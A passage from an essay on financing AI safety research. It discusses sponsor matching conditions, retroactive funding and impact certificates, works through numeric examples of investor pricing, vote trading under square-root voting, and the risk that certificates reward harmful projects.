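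Sponsors can attach conditions as well. According to *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury*, Gitcoin asked the organisers of each funding area in its late-2025 programme to raise money elsewhere first. Gitcoin could reduce or withdraw its contribution if they raised less than 80% of their goal. At launch, Gitcoin had committed $1.175 million and outside funders had committed $632,500. It is unclear how much of the $632,500 the outside funders would have given anyway.

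### Paying for results afterwards

Judging finished work is usually easier than predicting which work will succeed. Under retroactive funding, a sponsor waits to see which projects prove useful, then pays the people responsible. It resembles a prize, except that nobody has to define the task in advance, so it could reward a safety tool that no sponsor thought to request.

Researchers still need money to live on while they work, and they can raise it by selling impact certificates to investors at the start of a project. Whoever holds the certificates later can sell them to a sponsor that values the result. If the project fails, the investors bear the loss, not the researcher or the sponsor. Manifund has compared its early grants to Timaeus to shares in a start-up, and certificates would create a real market for such shares.

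Suppose a new evaluation tool would cost $40,000 to build, has a one in four chance of success, and would be worth $200,000 to a sponsor if it succeeded. An investor who can spread the risk over many projects should pay up to $50,000 for the certificates, so the researcher can start work. If the investor thinks there is only an even chance that the sponsor will keep its word, the certificates are worth $25,000, which is too little to cover the cost, and nobody builds the tool. If the sponsor is certain to pay, but only after three years, an investor who wants a 10% annual return will offer about $37,600, which is also too little.

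A sponsor that promises to buy certificates after a tool is built has a reason to break its promise, because anyone can use the finished tool for free. The promise is credible only if the sponsor sets the money aside in advance or has a reputation for paying that it wants to keep. When several sponsors value the tool, each also has a reason to let the others buy the certificates. Retroactive funding therefore helps donors choose better projects but does not reduce free-riding among them.

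Trials have mostly not tested whether a buyer would appear. Manifund tried impact certificates for small forecasting projects in 2023, but it had recruited a buyer beforehand. A Gitcoin programme for tools that help communities fund public goods ended with retroactive rewards, according to *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round*. The programme ran only from October 2025 to March 2026, which is too short to see whether a tool lasts.

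Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has run a larger retroactive programme in which selected members vote on who gets the money. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines how voters could manipulate several possible voting rules. Under one rule, a member who puts tokens behind a project gives it votes equal to the square root of the number of tokens. Suppose two members have 100 tokens each and favour different projects. If they vote separately, each can give their favourite 10 votes. If they agree to split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets about 7 votes from each member, or about 14 in total. Voters have better information when they wait for results, but they can still trade votes in this way.

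None of these programmes has shown whether certificates or retroactive rewards produce more useful AI safety research than ordinary grants do.

### When investors profit from dangerous projects

A certificate's price can't fall below zero, so investors share in the benefit when a project goes well but lose only their stake when it does serious harm. This could draw money towards projects that are bad on average.

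In the earlier example, each published finding brings safety teams $10 million of benefit, but one in 100 also causes $2 billion of harm, so publishing a finding does $10 million more harm than good on average. If a sponsor promised to pay $10 million for each harmless finding and nothing for harmful ones, investors would pay up to $9.9 million for each finding's certificate. The sponsor's promise would therefore make the world worse, even though the sponsor would pay only for good results.

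The sponsor could instead cap its payment at what a project seemed worth when it started, counting the possible harm. It would then pay nothing for any of these findings, including the 99 that did no damage. But it would have to judge years later, knowing that nothing went wrong, how risky the research had looked at the time. This brings back much of the difficult forecasting that retroactive funding was meant to avoid.

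Making investors insure against the harm would give them a reason to avoid dangerous projects, but few could cover a $2 billion loss. A sponsor could more easily limit certificates to work that is unlikely to do much damage, such as repairing a widely used library or writing its documentation. Users can also judge that kind of work fairly quickly, so investors would get their money sooner.
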